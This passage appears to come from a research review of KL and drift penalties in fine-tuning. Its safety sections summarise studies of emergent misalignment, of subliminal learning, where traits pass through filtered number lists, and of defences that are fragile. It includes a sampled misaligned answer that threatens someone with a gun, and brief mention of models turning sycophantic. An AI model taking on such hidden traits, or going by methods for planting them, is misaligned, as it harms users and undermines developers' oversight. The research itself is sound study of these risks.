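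Zhou's method, per-problem base anchoring, samples eight answers to each training problem from the original model. If any answer is correct, the method uses the normal GRPO loss for that problem; otherwise, it replaces that loss with a KL penalty towards the original model. It used the penalty for about 70% of the training problems. Across three training runs, the trained models solved 29.0% of test problems in one attempt and 73.0% in 256 attempts.

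The controls used the same data and the same number of sampled answers. Boundary problems are those the original model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. The last column gives the change from the original model, in percentage points.

| Version | One attempt | 256 attempts | Boundary problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 |
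| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Bonus for varied output | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Protecting a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Dropping the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Applying the KL penalty to every problem more than halved the loss on boundary problems compared with the finished GRPO run. But GRPO stopped at step 300 lost slightly less on those problems than the penalised run and solved more in one attempt. This suggests that the penalty did no more than early stopping would have done.

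Per-problem anchoring also beat the early-stopped run in every column, so under-adaptation can't explain its result. Protecting random problems did much worse, which suggests the choice of problems matters. Dropping the protected problems achieved a good part of the benefit. The anchor itself appears to add about 2 points in one attempt, 3 points in 256 attempts and 14 points on boundary problems.

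The evidence for these smaller differences is limited because Zhou ran each control once, with one setting. A better-tuned KL penalty applied to every problem might have beaten early stopping. Zhou also compared the controls by the number of problems solved rather than by KL, so the comparison tests whether abilities survived, not how far the outputs drifted.

Zhou's penalty also uses the k1 estimator, which exerts no pull towards the original model if the code differentiates it directly as a loss. Per-problem anchoring would then amount to dropping the protected problems and adding noise, so its advantage over dropping them would need another explanation. The KL penalty on every problem used the same estimator, so the same fault could explain why it did no better than early stopping. Checking the gradient numerically would settle both points.

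### Equal scores and unequal tuning

Two models with the same target score may have learned different things. Zhou's GRPO run solved 25.0% of problems in one attempt at both step 300 and step 1,000, but its loss on boundary problems grew from 16 to 39 points between those steps. The attention-only run by Kaplan and colleagues learned the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts. A test that mostly rewarded the format would have matched this run with a model that had learned both.

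Many of the bar exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so a model can answer them by recall or by legal reasoning. If a penalised and an unpenalised model both score 75%, but the unpenalised one relies more on recall, its extra drift might come from memorising the training questions. The penalty would then appear to reduce drift partly because the two models learned different things. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching models on several measures, such as accuracy, loss and separate scores for new and reworded questions.

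Matching also needs a task with room for improvement. If the original model scores 88% and every fine-tuned model scores between 88% and 90%, the target scores hardly distinguish a model that learned a lot from one that learned nothing. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues avoided tasks on which the original model already did well.

Unequal tuning can bias an otherwise well-matched comparison. If researchers try 20 values of λ for the penalised model and one learning rate for the baseline, the penalised model has more chances to get a good result, including by luck. Joshi and colleagues tried twice as many settings for self-distillation as for ordinary fine-tuning, and pointed out that this favoured self-distillation. Several earlier studies of forgetting had used one fixed recipe or chosen the learning rate by target score alone.

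*A Deafening Silence* (2026) shows that a method's apparent benefit can depend heavily on the learning rate used to test it. The paper tested a method meant to reduce forgetting by changing how training updates the output layer. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the method reduced forgetting by 58% at a learning rate of 0.00001 but by only 7% at 0.001. In a 410-million-parameter model, it hardly affected target learning at low rates but cut it by about half at 0.001.

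*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports results for its penalty at several values of λ, including one chosen to protect old abilities and one chosen to improve the target score. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varies the main settings of every method, such as the learning rate for full fine-tuning and the rank for LoRA, then compares the resulting curves.

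Fair tuning can take only a few runs. Joshi and colleagues tested a search that starts with the smallest batch size, lowers the learning rate if earlier abilities have fallen by more than 2 points, and raises it otherwise. It took 4 runs per task, compared with 21 for the full search. It found an equally good setting on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam questions its combined score for learning and retention was 2.7 points lower.

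## Safety experiments: penalties meant to keep harmful training from spreading

Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour as well as erase abilities. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Later studies produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

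Emergent misalignment is a demanding test because a penalty has to stop harmful behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour it is trained on. Developers sometimes want that narrow behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes plausible but wrong medical advice for testing students and must still grade their answers truthfully. Even when nobody wants the narrow behaviour, how well the model learns it serves as the target score, which shows whether the model has under-adapted.

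### A KL penalty on the harmful data itself

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Their four criteria were that a defence should prevent broad misalignment, allow the narrow misbehaviour, let the model learn harmless tasks, and keep its answers coherent.

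They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. GPT-4o-mini then scored the model's answers to 24 general prompts and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The KL penalty used the same examples that taught the harmful behaviour, so it directly opposed the task loss.

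The table shows the share of misaligned answers for two of the four datasets.

| λ | Code: general prompts | Code: in-domain | Medical: general prompts | Medical: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 5.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

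The researchers chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison. At that weight, general misalignment fell by about 90% on all four datasets, but in-domain misalignment also fell by 31% to 62%. At λ = 1, the medical model gave almost no bad advice of any kind, much like the original model. Results on the larger Qwen2.5-32B were similar. With medical data, λ = 0.1 cut general misalignment from 35.4% to 2.5% and in-domain misalignment from 64.3% to 37.7%.

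Under-adaptation therefore explains part of the benefit at λ = 0.1 and probably nearly all of it at λ = 1. It doesn't explain the results at λ = 0.03, where general misalignment fell by 87% for code and by about half for medical advice, while the models misbehaved in-domain almost as often as before. The weak penalty seems to have limited the spread of harmful behaviour, though these are single runs and the code model had little general misalignment to remove. Measuring how much of this effect remains at λ = 0.1 would require a comparison with an unpenalised checkpoint that also gives bad medical advice 36% of the time, as in the matching procedure of the previous section.

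The clearest sign of under-adaptation comes from a harmless task. OpSwap is a set of arithmetic problems that swap the meanings of the operators, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's scores on the three altered versions of OpSwap from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before fine-tuning.

The penalty did less damage on other tasks. On reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 41.6% and the penalised one 44.6%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but a stronger penalty of β = 1 left it at 61%, below where it started. The Faroese answers are passages copied from a text, so the original model may already have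 given the right words a fair probability, whereas OpSwap requires tokens to which the original model gives very low probability.

Even so, the loss formula doesn't account for a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct token almost no probability. With a task loss of −ln p and a forward-KL penalty of weight λ, the total is lowest at

p = 1/(1 + λ),

which is 91% for λ = 0.1. Reverse KL gives about 89% if the token's original probability was 0.01%. A model that minimised this loss would have learned most of the new arithmetic. Either training stopped well short of the minimum, or the code weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula implies, for example by summing KL over tokens while averaging the task loss. Logging the two terms separately would distinguish these explanations.

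Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from a form of replay. They mixed in harmless instruction examples, equal to 5% of the training data, and chose ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut general misalignment by 94% on average without reducing in-domain misbehaviour. But the replayed examples covered many subjects, while they applied the KL penalty only to the harmful data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. A feature penalty in the same study changed almost nothing at any of five weights, so it was probably too weak to count as a test.

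### A KL penalty on other domains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained on bad medical advice but computed the KL penalty on good and bad advice in other domains, such as finance. The task loss could then change the medical answers freely while the penalty worked to limit changes in the other domains.

In an early round of these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples made the model give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, the researchers could train a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. Under-adaptation can't explain the drop in misaligned answers, because the penalised model learned to give bad medical advice at least as well, and neither can memorisation,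 because the general questions were not in the penalty set.

Mixing in good advice from other domains did not achieve the same result. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. The researchers eliminated general misalignment only by diluting the bad advice to one part in twelve, but the model then clearly under-adapted, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

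Some models trained with a weaker penalty scored zero for misaligned answers on the general questions, but had still learned the general misbehaviour too weakly for it to show. They began to give misaligned answers when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Models trained with a stronger penalty gave none even after this scaling. Most studies of drift penalties could add this check, because it needs no further training.

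#### How long the effect lasts

When the researchers continued training a narrowly misaligned model without the KL penalty, it became broadly misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues call the defence fragile for this reason.

Soligo and colleagues traced the reversal to a difference between the two solutions. The general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, reached a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one, with a smaller change in the weights. It also held up better when random noise was added to the weights. Training on the task loss therefore pushes the model towards the general solution, even though the data contains only medical questions, and the penalty has to keep counteracting that push. The general solution also drifted further from the original model, with about twice the KL of the narrow solution on both medical and general questions.

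*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes in a selected set of internal features linked to misalignment. This worked over one pass through the data, but in longer runs misalignment eventually returned while the penalty was still active. The model may have learned to produce the same behaviour through internal pathways that the penalty did not cover. Testing a penalty after one epoch therefore does not show whether it will still work after five.

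### Protecting a model with about 300 examples

A penalty set rarely covers every situation in which a model might misbehave. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) built this limitation into their experiment by using only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice. They split every dataset into training and evaluation parts, and tested alignment on broad questions that the 300 examples did not cover.

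They compared seven methods, running most of them at several strengths. For each run, they plotted the share of bad medical answers against the share of aligned general answers. The best points for each method form a trade-off curve, and a method is better if its curve lies further out on both axes. Comparing these curves serves much the same purpose as matching runs on target score.

Mixing the 300 examples into training did not help and slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples did better, and tied with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers for the best trade-off curve. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further, but no method eliminated the trade-off.

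This result appears to contradict that of Kaczér and colleagues, who found that replay beat KL. Different inputs probably explain much of the difference. Azarbal and colleagues gave both methods the same texts, and KL won. Kaczér and colleagues gave texts from outside the harmful domain only to the replay method. The number of replayed examples can't be the reason, since it was similar in both studies (270, which is 5% of 5,400, and 300). Their variety might be, because Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing worked better with a more diverse safety dataset. The two studies also used different models and different thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned.

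#### Near and distant examples

A second experiment tested how close the protective examples must be to the behaviour at risk. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, a habit known as sycophancy. The protective examples showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

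A KL penalty on the protective examples and a penalty on internal features both looked promising. Removing the part of each task update that conflicted with the protective data did best, but results varied so much across six training runs that the ranking is uncertain. The choice of examples had a clearer effect, since only protective examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems.

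A toy experiment illustrates the memorisation explanation. The researchers taught the same kind of model to assign a colour to a point and a trigger word, with words from seven categories such as foods, animals and emotions. They then retrained it to swap the colours when the trigger word was about a positive emotion, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category restored the right answers for that word but mostly not for other words in its category. With five words from a category, accuracy recovered on the rest of that category and, for most choices of category, on others too. But accuracy on words about negative emotions recovered slowly, and adding those words rarely helped with other categories. These runs used replay, so they don't show that a KL penalty would need as many words.

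### Stopping early

The simplest alternative to a penalty is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this for training on insecure code, using GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, saved checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 steps, and had the models complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model, when trained on secure code, wrote that it would end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun.

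The researchers defined emergent misalignment as a statistically significant difference between the insecure and secure versions. Only two of the 12 open models had it in both runs, and each was larger than 200 billion parameters. Seven runs had it in total. For each of these runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the difference was not yet significant and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

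In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%, and the average across all seven was 93%. Training of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, could be stopped at step 8 with 93% of the skill learned in one run and all of it in the other. OpenAI does not give customers GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers cut that model's learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

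Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and the researchers used the same 240 sentences to choose each checkpoint and to judge whether it was safe, which introduces the selection bias described in the theory section.

Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, at 39% progress on average, compared with 93% for code, and none could keep 90% of the task while avoiding misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the advice is too close in meaning to their test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety, for a model to learn one without the other.

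#### Twenty-nine schedules and no gain

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful result. According to the conference abstract, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others cycled it up and down. They wanted to know whether a different training path could produce a model that had learned the advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

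They compared every pair of runs. When one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, they counted the difference in alignment as a possible gain, and they recorded the largest such difference. This difference shrank steadily as they collected more answers, which is how sampling noise behaves. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In their other experiments too, misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell.

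Differences in measurement and subject matter help reconcile these findings. Schreiber and Goldstein measured learning as a skill score, which can level off while the training loss continues to fall. Stopping at step 8 probably left the loss higher but reduced the skill little or not at all. The 29 schedules were compared on the loss itself, so the same early stop would not have counted as a gain. Financial advice also resembles medical advice more than it resembles code, and both early stopping and the weak KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues separated the narrow lesson from the broad one most easily in code.

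A penalty tested only on insecure code needs an early-stopped baseline, and Kaczér and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Soligo and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for a penalty because they obtained it on medical advice, where early stopping did not work. However, they used a much smaller model than the ones in which code caused consistent misalignment.

### Subliminal learning: a trait hidden in numbers

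In subliminal learning, unlike in emergent misalignment, a person can't see the harm by reading the training data. A developer tells one model, the teacher, to love owls or to be malicious, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that is not a number. The developer then trains a second copy of the same model, the student, on the lists, and the student picks up the teacher's trait.

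*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, which the first section cited for the drawbacks of its KL penalty, tested a full range of penalty weights on a malicious trait. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with rank-8 LoRA on up to 10,000 number lists for ten epochs.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
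| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on one direction | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The KL rows trace a trade-off curve, and the penalty on one direction lies well outside it. The low rates, 6.5% and 3.6%, are too noisy to rank, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 3.2 points across three training runs.

How much the lost accuracy matters is less clear. The task score is accuracy on the training lists, which are close to random, so a student that scores 99.9% has largely memorised them. The KL penalty certainly made the student learn less of its training data, which is consistent with under-adaptation, but a developer might not need the student to memorise lists of numbers. Accuracy on held-out lists would be a better measure of useful learning. Comparing the penalised student with an unpenalised checkpoint at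 87.6% accuracy would show whether the KL penalty did more than stopping training early would.

#### A penalty on one number

The narrower penalty depends on a single number. Before training, the researchers prepared five questions, each with two safe and two malicious answers. They measured how a malicious instruction changed the probabilities the original model gave these answers, and used the pattern of change to define a direction. Every five steps during training, the code measured how far the student had moved in that direction. The penalty was zero inside a small band around the starting point and grew with the square of the distance outside it. It did not apply to any other kind of change in the student.

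Such a penalty could easily overfit its few questions, so the researchers ran what was in effect a held-out test. They wrote three differently worded sets of questions for the owl trait, A, B and C. A penalty computed on set A cut drift on that set from 8.3 to almost zero. It also cut drift by 96% on set B (from 8.1 to 0.4) and by 83% on set C (from 6.7 to 1.1), so memorising the wording of set A explains at most a small part of the effect.

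Another control weakens the claim that the exact direction matters. The researchers built a false direction by shuffling the animal labels in the same questions. Penalising this direction cut the student's preference for owls from 15.4% to 2.6%, nearly as low as the 2.0% with the true direction, even though a drift of 1.9 remained along the true owl direction. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the true one reduced the preference only to 13.0%. Constraining answers to questions about animals seems to suppress the preference, whether or not the labels are right.

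On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty also lowered training accuracy by about 4 points in the animal experiments. It protects only against traits the developer has thought of in advance, whereas a general KL penalty doesn't require the developer to specify them.

### Penalties that strengthen the hidden trait

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that restricting fine-tuning increased the spread of a teacher model's bias instead of reducing it. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number lists from a biased teacher, this time one biased towards cats. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA at rank 1, the most restricted form, it did so 87% of the time.

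Explicit weight penalties had the same effect. With 10,000 lists and LoRA at rank 128, a student trained without a penalty never named the cat. With a penalty on the size of the LoRA weights, students named it about 80% of the time, whether the penalty used absolute values or squares. In a related set-up, the teacher answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered its answers to remove any sign of its bias towards Catholicism. A penalty on squared weights raised the transfer of this bias from 26% to 52% at rank 256, but only from 14% to 21% under full fine-tuning.

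A third experiment used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model on existing preference pairs. The researchers selected pairs for which instructing the teacher to love owls made it favour the preferred answer more. At β = 0.02 the students barely acquired a liking for owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened this liking at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning, although a larger β is supposed to keep the student closer to its reference model.

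Their explanation is that regularisation favours simple solutions. A student with many free weights can memorise the lists one by one, making a small adjustment for each. A slight preference for cats is a single adjustment that makes all the lists a little more probable, because the model that wrote them had that preference. A weight penalty discourages the many adjustments that memorising needs, so the student is more likely to lower the loss by acquiring the preference.

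Experiments with more data support this. With 500,000 different lists, every student acquired a strong preference for cats, even under full fine-tuning. At high ranks, students trained on 10,000 lists repeated 40 times memorised them within a few epochs and had a weaker preference than students that had seen 25,800 lists twice. Memorising the task data limited the spread of the preference here, but if a student memorised a penalty set, the preference could still spread.

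#### Whether the results conflict

Both subliminal-learning studies used the same student model for their number lists, but they differ in almost everything that matters for a penalty.

| | *Trait-Direction Drift* | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty limits | Output probabilities, or one direction in them | Size of the weight changes, or β in DPO |
| Transfer without a penalty | 29.6% (malicious answers) | About 0% (cats, rank 128) |
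| LoRA rank | 8 | 1 to 256, and full fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | The same for all runs | The one with the most transfer |

The first row matters most. A weight penalty limits only how far the weights move, and even a small move can change many answers. An output penalty directly opposes the change in answers if its inputs bring out the trait. DPO's β is like a weight penalty in this respect, because its implied KL penalty covers only the stored pairs (see the section on derivations), so answers to other prompts can still change.

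The two studies also had different starting points. Feng and colleagues added penalties to students that had not acquired the trait, so transfer could only rise. At rank 8 without a penalty, their student already named the cat about 60% of the time. The other study started from rank 8, where the restriction on the weights may already have had its effect, and tested whether a further penalty on the outputs could undo that effect.

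The choice of learning rate also makes the November study closer to a worst case than to typical practice. When the researchers instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out lists, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred most strongly at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. A developer who tunes the learning rate for the task may therefore see a weaker effect, or none.

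The results don't contradict each other, but they show that not every penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier self will stop a trait from spreading. There is reason to expect the same problem with emergent misalignment, because Soligo and colleagues found that the general, harmful solution needs a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one. A penalty on the weights should then favour the general solution, while a penalty on outputs in other domains should favour the narrow one. None of these studies tested that prediction directly. Feng and colleagues measured the students' preferences but not their KL from the original model, so the penalised students may have drifted less overall and still acquired more of the trait. Measuring both the preference and KL on ordinary chat, in one run with a weight penalty and another with an output penalty, would show which of the two kinds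 of drift each penalty controls.

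## Correlational evidence: whether lower drift means less lost ability

People who use a fine-tuned model care whether it can still write programs, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Drift matters to them only as a stand-in for these abilities, and it can be a poor one. In the SAFE-DRIFT and PRISM experiments, some models improved despite drifting more, and others forgot more despite drifting less. A penalty can therefore lower drift without protecting any useful ability. The evidence linking drift to forgetting (lost scores on earlier abilities) is mostly correlational.

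### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning at equal scores

The best-known evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

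The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. They fine-tuned the language model at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, which reduces the risk of the unfair comparisons that Joshi and colleagues found elsewhere. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with sharp losses. Fine-tuning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry did not improve the trade-off.

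Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current answers. This shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would rarely write. They tested this on chemistry with four training objectives. Models trained with the two on-policy objectives forgot less and had a lower KL at the same score, whether or not the objective also penalised wrong answers.

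### ParityMNIST and the labels with minimal KL

The researchers studied the link between KL and forgetting in more detail using ParityMNIST, a problem small enough for thousands of runs. A network sees a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different models can score 100%.

They trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting on clothing. They compared reinforcement learning (with and without a KL penalty) to supervised fine-tuning on several sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. They collected about 500 results for each method by varying the learning rate, schedule and checkpoint.

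When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL, the methods fell on a single curve that accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Other measures of change accounted for less.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by F | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity (squared distance) | 0.55 |
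| Change in weights (absolute values) | 0.34 |

Some of this fit may reflect training time, because KL and forgetting both tend to grow across checkpoints. The shared curve is more persuasive because the methods traded off learning and forgetting differently.

Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which perfectly accurate labels would keep the model closest to the original. They set the original model's probabilities for wrong digits to zero and rescaled the rest. If the original model gives each even digit 18% and each odd digit 2% for an image of a 4, the minimal-KL labels give each even digit 20%, for a reverse KL of 0.11. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.71.

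Models fine-tuned on the minimal-KL labels forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the curve, because the researchers deliberately lowered KL and forgetting fell. But different labels also change the size and direction of every update, so KL may not be the only cause. The researchers did not run this test on language models. The fit between KL and forgetting was also weaker there (R² = 0.71), which they attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

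### Why KL on the new task might predict forgetting elsewhere

All of these KL values were measured on the new task. In ParityMNIST, the researchers measured KL on digits and forgetting on clothing. Earlier work linked forgetting to drift on the old tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues argue that measuring this drift is infeasible for a large model because it has a practically unlimited number of old tasks.

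The researchers expect new-task KL to work because of a pattern they found in individual training steps. They compared each update with the direction in which the loss on clothing rises fastest. Updates that caused more KL on digits pointed more strongly in that direction. The same weights serve both tasks, so a large change in how they handle one is likely to disturb the other. However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism.

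Under the Fisher approximation, lower drift on the new task may not mean less lost ability when the old and new tasks are sensitive to different weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. F is 1 for a and 0.01 for b on the new task, and the reverse on the old task. Moving a by 0.2 causes a KL of 0.02 on the new task and 0.0002 on the old one. Moving b by 0.2 swaps these two values, so the update with less new-task KL does more damage to the old task.

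In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Pinsker's inequality to bound the loss of reward on an old task by the KL on that task's prompts. They argue that KL on the current task can replace KL on the old task only when the two tasks are similar enough. When they trained vision-language models on five varied reasoning tasks in sequence, GRPO's usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, slowed learning without reducing forgetting.

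### Weaker results in later studies

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained models on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). One version of fine-tuning used the original model's correct answers and another used a larger model's. They estimated forward KL on 100 examples of the target task. Each cell below gives the KL, then the average number of points lost on other tasks.

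| Model and target task | Fine-tuning, own answers | Fine-tuning, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
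| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation across these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. Much of the correlation comes from GRPO, which had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation falls to 0.37. The relation is also not monotonic, because of the two fine-tuned models in each row, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows.

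KL is even less informative across tasks. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while Qwen fine-tuned on its own MMLU answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. The very large Countdown values suggest that KL was summed over whole answers, in which case longer answers would raise it.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report a third test in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. Context distillation trains a model to predict text as well without an earlier passage as it would with that passage in its context. The researchers compared this with several kinds of fine-tuning on invented news stories and biomedical documents. For two models, they correlated KL per token on the training data with forgetting on IFEval and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

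| Model | Training data | Correlation, IFEval | Correlation, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

KL therefore had a mostly moderate positive correlation with forgetting on the news stories, and a negative one in three of the four biomedical cases. But each correlation uses only six runs, so a measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, and none of the eight differs reliably from zero. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small samples. Their result casts doubt on a universal law but does not refute it.

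*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats output KL as an incomplete predictor and examines the model's attention circuits instead. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind earlier abilities than fine-tuning did. It also learned the new task more slowly, so under-adaptation may explain part of the difference.

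### Predicting forgetting and reducing it

The studies differ in what varied from run to run, which affects what their correlations mean.

| Study | What differed between runs | Relation between KL and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, ParityMNIST | Method, labels, learning rate, training time | R² = 0.96 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | Method and training settings | R² = 0.71 |
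| Chen and colleagues | Model, target task and method | Correlation of 0.52 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Method, within each model and dataset | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |

None of them varied only the weight of a KL penalty. The correlations may help a developer guess which of several finished models has forgotten most, but they don't show that adding a penalty would have made any of them forget less. The invented runs below illustrate the difference.

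| Run (invented data) | KL on new task | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.1 | 2 |
| Medium learning rate | 0.3 | 7 |
| High learning rate | 0.5 | 12 |
| High learning rate with KL penalty | 0.1 | 11 |

KL predicts forgetting perfectly across the first three runs. The penalty lowers KL to 0.1, but the model still loses 11 points instead of the 2 expected from those runs. This could happen if the high learning rate causes forgetting by changing weights that hardly affect answers on the new task.

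Training time can create a similar correlation, because longer training usually raises both KL and forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a link between KL and forgetting only for models that perform equally well on the new task, which removes some of the effect of training time.

A third factor can even reverse the relation. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a method that learns 15 tasks in sequence and merges related tasks into shared components, giving less weight to updates that caused more KL. Across the 11 tasks that joined an existing component, higher KL before the merge went with less forgetting (rank correlation −0.65). This is not evidence that raising KL protects a model, because the higher-KL updates also received less weight. The task with the highest KL caused no forgetting because the method merged it with a weight of only 0.25.

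#### Experiments that vary the penalty

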